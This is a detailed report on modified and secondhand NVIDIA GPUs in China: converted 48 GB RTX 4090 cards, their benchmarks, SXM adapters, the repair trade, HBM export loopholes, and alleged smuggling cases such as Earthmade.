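At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights (an "8B" model) needs 16 GB. For everyday use, developers often compress the weights to about 4 bits each, which loses some accuracy. Hardware Corner lists a 70B model in one 4-bit format at 38.9 GB. That is 0.56 bytes per weight instead of 0.5, because the file also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights.

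The following table uses these figures and sets aside a sixth of the memory for everything except the weights.

| Card memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | about 10B | about 36B |
| 48 GB | about 20B | about 71B |
| 96 GB | about 40B | about 143B |

The estimates agree with practice. *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*, a benchmark by the GPU rental company CloudRift, used a 4-bit model suited to each memory size: a 30B model for 24 GB, Llama 3.3 70B for 48 GB and the 106B GLM-4.5-Air for 96 GB. Going from 24 to 48 GB lets a single card run a 70B model.

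Much of the remaining memory goes to the text the model is working on. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per token at two bytes apiece, or about 0.33 MB per token across the model. A text of 16,000 tokens takes about 5.4 GB and one of 32,000 about 10.7 GB. Since the weights take 39 GB or more, the longer text leaves no memory for the computation itself. Consistent with this, Hardware Corner has a result for this model on the 48 GB card at 16,000 tokens but none at 32,000.

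Extra memory also helps with models that already fit. The 4-bit version of a 32B model takes 19.1 GB, which leaves about 5 GB on a standard RTX 4090 and 29 GB on a converted one. A company serving the model to customers could keep nearly six times as many conversations in memory on the converted card, and could also handle longer ones. In Hardware Corner's tests, the standard card ran the 32B model with a context of 16,000 tokens but not 32,000, and the 48 GB card ran it with 65,000.

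### Measured speed

When a model writes an answer for one user, the GPU has to read the weights from memory for every token, so its speed in tokens per second is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. In *Testing the 4090 48GB*, the programmer main-horse used this to check the bandwidth of 48 GB cards during temporary remote access to a server. Llama 3 8B at 16 bits produced 61 tokens a second, which works out at 916 GB/s. A 13B model produced 36 tokens a second, which works out at 931 GB/s, and occupied 26.7 GB, more than a standard card has. NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same die and 48 GB of slower memory, produced 33 tokens a second with the 13B model.

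The same test addresses several suspicions a buyer might have. Data copied to the card and back came out correct beyond the 24 GB mark, so the extra memory was real, not just a number in the firmware. The GPU reached 170 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly above NVIDIA's figure of 165 for the RTX 4090, so it wasn't an older chip with a new label. It also wasn't the slower RTX 4090 D. In image generation, the card was 4 to 5 percent slower than a standard RTX 4090, which main-horse attributes to a change in software settings. A short test on one server can't show how the cards hold up over months of use.

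Hardware Corner compared more cards, all with 4-bit models and 16,000 tokens of text. The table gives tokens per second for one user. A dash means the model is too big for the card.

| Model | RTX 4090, 24 GB | RTX 4090, 48 GB | RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB | RTX Pro 6000, 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 104 | 106 | 99 | 145 | 141 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38 | 33 | 25 | 51 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 18 | 14 | – | 28 |
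| gpt-oss 120B | – | – | – | – | 182 |
| Mistral Large 123B | – | – | – | – | 18 |

The 48 GB card matched the standard one on the small model but was about 14 percent slower on the 32B model. Hardware Corner doesn't explain the gap, which could come from the memory, the cooling or the power settings. The converted card was faster on every model than the RTX 6000 Ada, the official card with the same capacity, and cost $3,100 instead of $5,000. It runs a 70B model at eighteen tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, so one person can use the model comfortably.

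gpt-oss 120B is fast because it is a mixture-of-experts model. All its weights have to be in memory, but the GPU reads only a few billion of them for each token. Such a model needs a lot of memory but not much bandwidth, which suits a clamshell card well. gpt-oss 120B is too big for one 48 GB card but should fit on two.

### Compared with data-center accelerators

NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, and it has long been the standard accelerator for training large models. The B200 belongs to the generation after it. The next table compares their server versions with the two main converted cards. The RTX 5090 column describes the ordinary conversion, which leaves the memory at 32 GB.

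| | RTX 4090, 48 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 165 | 210 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| Memory | 48 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs, both directions added | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

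On paper, six converted RTX 4090s match one H100 in arithmetic and have 288 GB of memory in total, but they draw up to 2,700 watts. They may still be a good choice for a job that divides into separate pieces, such as answering questions from many users with a copy of a small model on each card. They are much weaker when they have to work together. An H100's link is fourteen times as fast as an RTX 4090's, because the H100 has NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and the gaming cards have only the ordinary expansion slot.

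NVIDIA also slows some of the hardware in its gaming cards. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the RTX 5090's matrix units run at half the speed they are capable of in the more accurate mode that training usually needs. The RTX Pro 6000, which uses the same die, reaches 504 trillion operations a second in that mode, compared with 210 for the RTX 5090. More memory wouldn't close that gap, so even a genuine 96 GB RTX 5090 would be worse for training than the RTX Pro 6000. The difference can be small in other work. In Hardware Corner's tests, the RTX 5090 was only 8 percent slower at processing a 16,000-token prompt with an 8B model.

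Software can work around slow links to some extent. *MAGI-1* (2025), a report on a video-generation model, describes fitting a 4.5B version on one standard RTX 4090, using 19 GB, by moving some of the stored data to the computer's main memory. The 24B version needed eight cards, each of which ran a different group of layers and passed its results to the next. The cards exchanged less data this way than if they had shared the work of every layer. At 16 bits the 24B model's weights take 48 GB, so a single 48 GB card would have no room for anything else, but fewer than eight such cards might be enough.

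### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new material. It takes much more memory than running the model. In a common setup, each weight needs 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the running averages the training method keeps. That adds up to 16 bytes per weight, so a 24 GB card has room for a model with 1.5 billion weights, a 48 GB card for 3 billion and a 96 GB card for 6 billion, not counting the memory needed for the data being processed.

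Most people with gaming cards use LoRA, a method that needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, or less if compressed. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) used LoRA on a server with eight standard RTX 4090s to train models that operate software through its screens. The 2B and 4B models fitted on one card, and the 8B models took two. The frozen weights of an 8B model fill 16 of the card's 24 GB, and the remaining 8 GB was evidently too little for the rest. A 48 GB card would have 32 GB left, so the 8B job would probably have fitted on one.

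There is little direct evidence about fine-tuning on a converted card. main-horse used LoRA to train the image model Flux on one and got results identical to a run on an RTX 6000 Ada, but ran out of time to record them properly. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to fail on a card that computes and stores data correctly. But fine-tuning keeps the GPU and memory busy for hours or days, so it tests the solder joints harder than a short benchmark does.

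A large main memory can partly replace memory on the card. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) presents software for training on several gaming cards and tests it on eight standard RTX 4090s in a server with 800 GB of main memory. The largest job applied LoRA to Qwen3-235B, whose weights take 470 GB at 16 bits. The eight cards have 192 GB between them, so the software had to keep most of the weights in main memory and copy them to the cards when needed. Eight converted cards would have 384 GB, which is still too little for the whole model at 16 bits, but the software would have less to copy. The paper's comparison machine had eight A800s, data-center GPUs with 80 GB each, for a total of 640 GB.

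### Training from the beginning

The best evidence on larger training runs comes from Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who trained a 2B language model, Puro-2B, from scratch on RTX 5090s with the standard 32 GB. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 cards for the first ten days and 96 for the following week. The model performed close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. The run took 22,514 GPU-hours, and they put its computing cost at $6,900.

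That price leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation, networking and salaries. The paper also calculates that an RTX 5090 does 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as an H200, which is an H100 with more memory. This overstates the advantage, because the RTX 5090 figure of $0.31 an hour is the team's own hardware and electricity costs spread over five years, while the H200 figure of $4.00 an hour is a commercial rental price that has to cover the owner's profit and idle time. Even so, a university group trained a useful small model on gaming cards for less than two of those cards cost in the United States in September 2026.

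Making the cards cooperate took a good deal of work. NVIDIA's driver doesn't let gaming cards send data directly to one another, so each transfer passes through main memory. The team changed the driver to allow direct transfers, which raised the speed in one direction from 31.5 to 56 GB/s. They also chose ways of dividing the model that needed little communication. With 24 cards each GPU sustained 238 trillion operations a second, and with 96 it dropped to 192, because the cards spent more of their time waiting for one another. (Both figures are above the 210 or close to it because most of the arithmetic used faster 8-bit numbers.)

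The 48 GB RTX 4090 may be worse off here than a standard card. main-horse expected a similar driver change to work on it but later reported that it didn't, because of a limit on how much of the card's memory other devices can address. Without the change, seven of these cards could combine 4 GB of data from each card at an effective 9.9 GB/s. During training, the cards must combine their gradients this way after every step. For an 8B model, combining the 16 GB of gradients would take about 1.6 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second over an H100's NVLink at its rated speed. That delay hardly matters when each step involves a minute of arithmetic, but with only two seconds of arithmetic per step, the cards would spend nearly half their time waiting.

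A cluster like the one at Tsinghua can't train models at the scale of the leading companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Ninety-six RTX 5090s running at the speed Luo and colleagues measured would need 65 years. Sixteen thousand of them could in theory finish in under five months, but each card had already lost a fifth of its speed when the cluster grew from 24 cards to 96. At 16 bytes per weight, a single copy of the model in training takes 6.5 TB, which would fill more than 200 cards with 32 GB or 135 with 48 GB. That requires at least 17 eight-card servers, which would have to exchange data constantly over links much slower than the ones Meta designed the training run for.

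## Chips taken from retired servers, faulty modules and mining cards

Chinese buyers also get data-center accelerators secondhand, often from retired servers. Reusing one takes different work from rebuilding a gaming card. The HBM is inside the GPU's package, so the memory moves with the GPU. Many of these GPUs also come on modules that don't fit an ordinary expansion slot, so a buyer without the right server needs an adapter or a new board.

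### Why the memory stays with the GPU

An HBM stack needs far more connections than a GDDR chip, which has 32 data lines. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a count of over 1,000 wires between one stack of HBM3E, a recent type, and the processor next to it. Neither a circuit board nor the package's ordinary carrier can hold wires as close together as this requires, so the maker mounts the GPU and memory on an interposer, an extra layer with much finer wiring.

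A new board for such a package is simpler than a gaming card's in one respect, because its designer doesn't have to route hundreds of memory lines across it. Supplying power is harder, and TechPowerUp described the H100's 700-watt server module as crowded with power parts. Soldering is also riskier than on a gaming card, since the package holds several pieces of silicon, the memory tolerates heat poorly, and a mistake can destroy the memory along with the GPU.

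### Running a module without its server

NVIDIA often sells the same data-center GPU in two forms. Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* lists the A100 as both a two-slot expansion card and an SXM module. An SXM module is a small board that lies flat on a larger baseboard inside the server, with power and data connectors on its underside. The H100's connectors are laid out differently from the A100's, so an H100 module doesn't fit an A100 baseboard.

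The supply voltage can differ too. ServeTheHome's *Inspur NF5488M5 GPU Baseboard Assembly* shows a server with eight SXM3 modules of the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. Each module runs on 54 volts and draws 350 to 400 watts. An ordinary PC supplies its graphics card with 12 volts, so an adapter for these modules would need a converter or a separate power supply.

The V100's SXM2 version takes 12 volts and is much easier to adapt. NVIDIA keeps the socket's wiring under non-disclosure agreements, but Chinese companies sell adapter boards for it. Benchoff (2025), in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, worked out the wiring by testing one of these boards with a multimeter. The board had a 400-contact socket, two power plugs, a fan controller and little else. It lacked the second socket, used for NVLink, because it holds only one module. Benchoff then published a design that anyone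 can use to make a similar board.

The adapter can be this simple because the module already has the power parts the GPU needs. The GPU package stays on the module, and the user only has to plug in the module and screw it down.

The blogger tymscar used such an adapter to run a V100 in a gaming PC beside an RTX 4080. The module cost about £150 and the adapter about £50. The V100 has only 16 GB of memory but reads it at 900 GB/s, nearly as fast as an RTX 4090. Together, the two cards ran a compressed 27B model at about 32 tokens a second. The adapter's fan produced 82 decibels until tymscar rewired it, the setup needed old NVIDIA software, and the system sometimes failed to detect the V100 after a restart. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* covers a similar build by a YouTuber who paid $100 for the module and $100 for the adapter.

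Benchoff also ran a V100 module from a small ARM computer, as described in *Solebox*. It produced 52 tokens a second with Llama 2 7B at 16 bits. The weights take about 13.5 GB, so the GPU read roughly 700 GB from memory each second. Once the model had loaded, the link to the rest of the computer was only 1 percent busy. Losing NVLink therefore has almost no effect on speed when the model fits on one module.

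These are hobby projects with an old GPU, and there is less evidence for newer modules. Zuhair reported in *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* that an adapter for H100 modules had appeared online. This suggests that someone designed a board, but not that the board can reliably power and cool a 700-watt module.

A data-center GPU may also fail to work in an ordinary PC even when it is physically connected. In *Problem with A100 80GB*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes trying an A100 on a desktop motherboard. The computer detected the card, but the driver reported an error and the card didn't warm up. Older desktop boards often can't reserve enough address space for a GPU with this much memory, which may have been the cause. A broken card could produce the same symptoms, so someone buying a used A100 needs a suitable server to test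 it.

### The trade in used A100s and H100s

In August 2025 the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported a surge of used AI systems entering China from overseas. Its article *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* said the surge was triggered by a Chinese ban on the H20, the slower accelerator that NVIDIA designed to meet US export rules. The newspaper cited unnamed industry sources for its account of large volumes of retired equipment.

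Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* summarizes the report as saying that firms were stripping down A100 and H100 cards and turning them into custom systems for running AI models. It doesn't give the method or the number of cards. "Stripping" could mean removing chip packages from their boards, or pulling modules out of old servers and plugging them into cheaper ones. The second is far easier and would produce the same kind of system. The report is therefore reasonable evidence of a secondhand trade, but weak evidence that firms were soldering chips.

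Tom's Hardware argues that even an old A100 was a better buy than a new H20, because the H20 has only a third to a seventh of the H100's AI performance. That gap matters for training, but how fast a model answers one user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which NVIDIA increased on the H20 for this purpose.

Price doesn't clearly favor the A100 either. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that an eight-GPU H20 server cost more than $139,400, or about $17,400 per GPU. A dealer in the Gamers Nexus documentary listed an 80 GB A100 at 75,000 yuan, or about $10,500, but a university buyer in the same film thought even an aging A100 would cost almost $20,000. Availability may explain the demand better, since Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

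### An accelerator made from defective ones

The university buyer was Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer who builds his department's AI servers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He showed Burke's team several A100s that the university had bought legally, for less than $10,000 each, shortly before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Chow said one of them was "modified from SXM", meaning it had started as a server module.

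Burke later told ChinaTalk that one of the university's accelerators appeared to be a defective unit rebuilt with parts from other defective units or spares, but he didn't say why he thought so. This accelerator is probably the card Chow described, although neither of them says so. NVIDIA made the A100 as both a module and an expansion card, so a builder could have taken a working package from a damaged module and soldered it to an expansion card whose own GPU had failed. An SXM adapter would also fit Chow's description, but not Burke's account of mixed parts.

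Most university researchers want only one or two GPUs, and a single module is of little use to them until it is converted to fit an expansion slot. Chow said that smugglers almost certainly move GPUs one at a time, and that a complete eight-GPU server is hard to bring in. Dealers therefore recommend the expansion-card version.

Some of the parts may come from factory rejects. The documentary describes middlemen who buy rejects from factories when the defect is fixable or unimportant, and other rejects that disappear from the scrap pile. Gamers Nexus also describes repair shops that build high-end cards with parts from NVIDIA's defective products. Burke was more cautious with ChinaTalk, saying that a defective accelerator goes into a bin and that what happens to it afterward is unclear. These accounts give no quantities, but a working GPU on a rejected board could enter the market this way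 without appearing in NVIDIA's sales figures.

### The A100 with 7,936 cores

Some A100s on the Chinese secondhand market have more cores than any A100 NVIDIA has officially sold. An X user, Jiacheng Liu, found them, and Tom's Hardware compiled their specifications. They have 7,936 cores in 124 processor blocks, compared with 6,912 cores in 108 blocks for the ordinary A100. One version also has 96 GB of memory.

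| | A100, 40 GB | 7,936-core version, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB | 7,936-core version, 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks in use, of 128 | 108 | 124 | 108 | 124 |
| HBM stacks in use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.56 TB/s | 1.56 TB/s | 1.94 TB/s | 2.16 TB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 312 | 358 | 312 | over 320 |

The evidence is mainly sellers' screenshots from GPU-Z, a program that displays a card's specifications. The sellers of the 96 GB version had hidden its top clock speed. The figure of 358 trillion operations equals the ordinary card's 312 multiplied by 124/108, so it was presumably calculated, not measured. Sellers on eBay asked $18,000 to $19,800 for the 96 GB version.

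Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese companies may have modified ordinary A100s, or that the cards may be NVIDIA prototypes or special models for one customer. A workshop would have trouble making the 96 GB version. It would have to enable sixteen processor blocks that NVIDIA had turned off, some of which might be faulty. It would also need a sixth functioning memory stack, and adding one to the interposer requires a packaging factory.

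The board looks more like a prototype. It has three power connectors, while the ordinary A100 expansion card has one, and NVIDIA offers no official driver support for it. A reader commenting on the article noticed that the device numbers in the screenshots matched those of two little-known A100 variants, the GRID A100A and A100B. Someone could have changed the numbers the card reports, so the match isn't proof, but a prototype is the simpler explanation for the extra memory. A workshop may still have repaired these cards or moved their packages to other boards.

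### Mining cards with the same die

NVIDIA also put the A100's die, the GA100, in the CMP 170HX, a card for cryptocurrency miners released in 2021. The card had part of the die disabled and only 8 or 10 GB of usable HBM. People have since removed factory-set limits on such cards, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reported in August 2026 that their resale prices had jumped as a result.

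A part that NVIDIA has turned off may still work, which makes the modification theory of the 7,936-core A100 somewhat more plausible than it first seemed. But this doesn't explain where a workshop would get a sixth stack if the original package lacked a working one. The mining cards also show that a product's name doesn't always indicate which chip is inside. A data center wouldn't have bought a CMP 170HX for AI in 2021, and an inventory of AI accelerators could easily have left it out.

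### Packages meant for taking apart

HBM is valuable even without the GPU. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an NVIDIA AI chip. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on HBM sales to China. The controls cover HBM stacks sold separately, but a company can still ship a package containing HBM if the processor inside is slow enough.

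Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe a trade that relies on this exception. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, supplies the chip-design company Faraday with HBM2E, an older type of HBM. Faraday has the packaging company SPIL mount it beside a cheap processor die and then ships the packages to China, where buyers desolder the memory. Patel and colleagues think the packages may use weak, low-temperature solder so that the memory comes off easily.

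SemiAnalysis presents the shipments as fact but the weak solder as its own guess. It also notes that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply after the controls took effect, although higher sales alone don't show what customers did with the memory. In August 2025 it wrote that the trade was continuing. The claim is specific enough for investigators to check, but both accounts come from SemiAnalysis.

There would certainly be demand for the memory, because Huawei would need more HBM once its stockpile ran out. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the bans, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators at about eight stacks each.

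Recovering HBM from a retired A100 would be much harder. NVIDIA built that package to last, and its memory stacks sit on very small solder joints surrounded by hardened resin. A workshop would have to remove each stack without cracking its thin layers of silicon, then attach it to another interposer. Removing the stacks could be fairly easy with a package designed to come apart. SemiAnalysis's account therefore gives little reason to think that workshops are also harvesting HBM from old accelerators.

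### Repair as a source of supply

In July 2025, about a dozen companies in China were repairing advanced NVIDIA AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s, two Shenzhen repair firms told Reuters. One firm repaired up to 500 chips a month at $1,400 to $2,800 each and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of the GPU's original price. Their work included fixing fans and circuit boards, diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts. NVIDIA, which can't legally service restricted products in China, said that using them without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But even a $2,800 repair costs far less than another A100, which suggests that repair can make economic sense.

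Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If the average is four years and failures happen at random, about 37 percent of a stock of chips would still be working after four years without repairs. Fixing four out of every five failures would raise that to about 82 percent. The four-in-five rate is illustrative, but the difference shows how much repair can matter when replacements are hard to get. At full capacity, the two Shenzhen firms could return 8,400 chips a year to service, although some might be the same chips repaired more than once.

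The real success rate depends on which part fails. Burke observed that on gaming cards the silicon usually outlasts cheap parts on the board. In data centers, however, HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures, according to Patel and colleagues. A shop can't replace a dead HBM stack as it would a bad GDDR chip, but the A100 and H100 can work around some less serious memory faults by substituting spare rows for a few bad ones.

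A skilled technician can also make one working accelerator from two broken modules if one has a dead GPU on a good board and the other has a good GPU on a cracked board. Even a faulty board that its owner has thrown away has value to a shop that salvages chips, as long as the package on it still works.

### What "scrapped" has to mean

Companies may call an accelerator scrapped when they remove it from a server, write off its value or send it to a recycler, but none of these steps stops the GPU from working. An accelerator that fails a test may still have a working GPU, and cutting the board in half can leave the GPU package intact.

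Taking a chip out of circulation requires breaking the die, for example by shredding the whole package. Shredding also destroys the memory stacks, which could be worth recovering if workshops learn how. A witness has to check that the package is still on the board before it is shredded. Otherwise, a recycler could truthfully certify that it shredded a ton of server boards after someone else had removed all the GPUs, and a chip registry that relied on the certificate would list working chips as destroyed.

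Owners have a good reason not to shred working chips, especially newer and more powerful ones, because they would lose the resale value. A V100 module is worth about £150, going by what tymscar paid, while an 80 GB A100 was worth $10,500 or more in 2025.

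## Where the cards come from, how many are converted and where the empty boards go

A workshop that rebuilds gaming cards needs a steady supply of them, but the United States doesn't allow exports of the best ones to China. Some of the cards arrived before the ban, and others are slower models NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Buyers abroad also get cards from shops and private sellers, and smugglers send larger shipments through third countries. Some cards may never have left China, because factories there assemble them.

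### Cards already in China

The RTX 4090 factory of late 2023 reportedly used cards that had reached China before that November's ban. That stock was finite, and it can't have supplied the later RTX 5090 conversions, because NVIDIA didn't launch that card until January 2025.

The pictures from 2023 and 2026 also suggest different suppliers. The pallets in the 2023 pictures look like a wholesale purchase, while the mix of brands on the benches in October 2026 looks more like the workshop was buying from many sellers. But a wholesaler could also have put together a mixed lot.

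The RTX 4090 D is easier to get as a donor card. NVIDIA designed it to stay under the US performance limit and sold it openly in China, so a workshop could buy one locally, without smuggling, and double its memory. Idle Chinese data centers were also reportedly reselling RTX 4090 D cards in 2025. A resold card may go to a workshop as a donor, or it may already be converted and going to its second owner. Estimates of the trade based on counting cards on offer will therefore count some of them twice. The resales also suggest that some operators had bought more of these cards than they could find customers for.

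Chinese factories are another possible source. Burke told ChinaTalk that many RTX 5090 cards are assembled in China and that the American authorities have no one at the end of the production line. A card that goes missing there never passes through a US port or appears in an American seller's records. Burke described this as a weakness in the system but had no figure for how many cards disappear. His one example was a university accelerator apparently built from defective parts, not a gaming card.

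### Buying cards one at a time

The best account of small-scale buying is the Gamers Nexus documentary, released in August 2025. Burke's team booked twenty days of hotels in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China and recorded more than twelve hours of interviews. Burke divided the trade into stages and looked for one person at each: a user, a middleman, a supplier, and someone who modified cards.

Burke started with Vinci Chow, the university lecturer with the A100s, whose name he had seen in an old Reuters story. Chow wouldn't reveal his suppliers but explained how to look for others. Burke then searched Alibaba for the names of banned GPUs, found them "everywhere", and wrote to the sellers. Most were puzzled that he wanted an interview, but two middlemen agreed to talk.

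One of them, Vincent, runs a trading company by himself and has no particular interest in GPUs. He asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned. When Burke said it was, Vincent objected that "you can just buy them on the market." Burke told ChinaTalk that Vincent thought the American rules were no concern of the Chinese government, and that he had no way to influence them anyway. A trader like this probably couldn't tell an investigator how a given card entered the country.

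The supplier was a Chinese national living in the United States who bought cards from Americans through Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace. The sellers may not have known where their cards were going. Gamers Nexus also describes a smuggler, possibly the same man, who drove around several western states with a GPU test rig in his Prius. Someone who buys from strangers has good reason to test each card before paying, since one dead or fake card could wipe out the profit on several others.

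Sending only the stripped GPUs to China, as this buyer did, saves the cost of shipping the heavy cooler and the board, which the workshop would throw away. It also means the riskiest part of the rework, removing the GPU, happens before the Chinese company pays for anything. Taking the GPU off its board doesn't exempt it from US export law, and Burke thought this buyer was the only person in the film who was definitely breaking the law.

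These interviews are stronger evidence than leaked footage because the people describe their own work, and they show that each stage of the trade exists. But Burke's team didn't follow any one card all the way from an American seller to a Chinese server, and the film can't show how much of the supply comes this way. A buyer who collected ten cards a day from private sellers, which would take a lot of driving, would get about 3,650 a year.

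At a testing company in Taiwan, where he wasn't allowed to film, Burke also saw NVIDIA Grace Blackwell systems, data-center machines far more powerful than a gaming card. An employee told him they would go to a customer in China after testing. Such systems don't need to be rebuilt, so a large smuggling trade can exist without supplying the workshops.

### Bulk shipments and the Earthmade case

US criminal cases give a better idea of the size of bulk shipments. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California who ran the company ALX Solutions. According to Tom's Hardware, they allegedly exported GPUs and other technology without licenses from October 2022 to July 2025. Export records showed a shipment in December 2024 and at least twenty earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

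A larger case followed on October 1, 2026, with the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment for conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money, over servers containing American GPUs. No court has ruled on these allegations.

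According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), a local news report, prosecutors allege in the indictment that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others told American manufacturers the servers were for permitted customers, shipped the servers to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and then sent them on to China. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two companies in Malaysia.

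The indictment alleges that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. It also alleges that two months later a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice said that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

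The case has attracted attention partly because of gaming cards, which Connor (2026) named in the headline of *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking where chips are, lists the GPUs in the servers as the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 is odd because the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the card wasn't on sale until 2025. The indictment may name it as an example of a controlled GPU, or some of the conduct may have gone on longer than the news reports suggest.

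Gaming cards were probably a small part of the total value. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s cost less than $13,000 at their launch price, and the rest of a server would cost far less than the remaining $268,000. If each server held eight GPUs, the price was about $35,000 per GPU, which is consistent with an H100. This order, at least, was almost certainly for data-center accelerators.

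Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone reworked these GPUs. Prosecutors describe complete servers, and a gaming card already installed in a server doesn't need a new board to fit. The buyer in China could have taken the machines apart later and sold the cards to a workshop, but that is speculation. The case is still good evidence that controlled gaming cards may be shipped in bulk alongside accelerators.

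Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, notes that prosecutors didn't name the manufacturer of the servers. He also describes a case from about six months earlier, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers allegedly went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them before they continued to China. The repackaging meant putting the servers in new boxes, presumably without removing the GPUs.

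### What happens to the empty boards

Every conversion leaves behind a board without a GPU or memory, usually with a working cooler. These leftovers can be sold legitimately for repairs. A cooler, fan or voltage regulator from an empty board can fix another card of the same model, and the whole board could replace a cracked one if a technician moves the GPU across. But a workshop that strips hundreds of identical cards produces far more spare coolers than other owners will need, which helps explain why the leftovers were so cheap in 2023.

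With its cooler back on, an empty board looks like a complete card and weighs nearly as much, so a dishonest seller can ask the price of a working RTX 5090 for it. The RTX 4090 with a plastic GPU that Nasir described would have fooled even a buyer who removed the cooler and took a quick look.

People can also cheat through returns, and the eBay reseller in Khan's report got back a stripped card. Stripped cards have also turned up in Hong Kong and among purchases from Amazon. A stripped card can come back as a return in at least two ways, so the missing chips did not necessarily go to a conversion workshop.

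The customer may have removed the GPU and sixteen memory chips, or paid someone to do it, and sold them. This would have taken only postage and a few hours' work, and a workshop would be the obvious buyer. Or the customer may have bought an empty board of the same model for a few dozen dollars, returned that, and kept the working card whole. The missing GPU would then still be on its original board, perhaps in a gaming PC, and the empty board would have come from a card that someone had stripped earlier. The reseller could tell which happened by comparing the returned board's serial number with a record of the one he sold.

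Both explanations require someone to have removed a GPU, so empty returns support the view that people strip these cards for parts. They don't show that the parts went to China. Where an empty board turns up is also weak evidence, because used electronics move between countries. An empty board found in the United States could have come from the American buyer in the Gamers Nexus film, who must have been left with many of them, but it could equally have come back from Shenzhen in a box of spares.

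Counting empty boards might one day be a useful check on the number of conversions, since each converted card should leave one. For now, cases become public only when a buyer complains, so boards that a workshop sends to a metal recycler are not counted.

### Thousands a day?

The highest published claim, from October 2026, is that thousands of RTX 5090s are converted a day, based on leaked footage. One way to test this is to calculate how many conversions that would be in a year.

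The table assumes that work goes on every day and that donor cards cost $3,800 each, roughly the cheapest US price in May 2026. "Thousands" has to mean at least 2,000.

| Conversions a day | Cards a year | Yearly cost of donors | H100s with equal 16-bit arithmetic, on paper | Power used by the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36,500 | $139 million | 7,750 | 21 MW |
| 500 | 182,500 | $694 million | 38,750 | 105 MW |
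| 2,000 | 730,000 | $2.8 billion | 155,000 | 420 MW |

The work wouldn't be an obstacle. If removing a cooler takes ten minutes, about 42 people working eight-hour shifts could remove 2,000 a day. If each finished card spends two hours on a test rig, 167 rigs running day and night would be enough. An electronics factory of ordinary size could manage this, or several workshops could share it.

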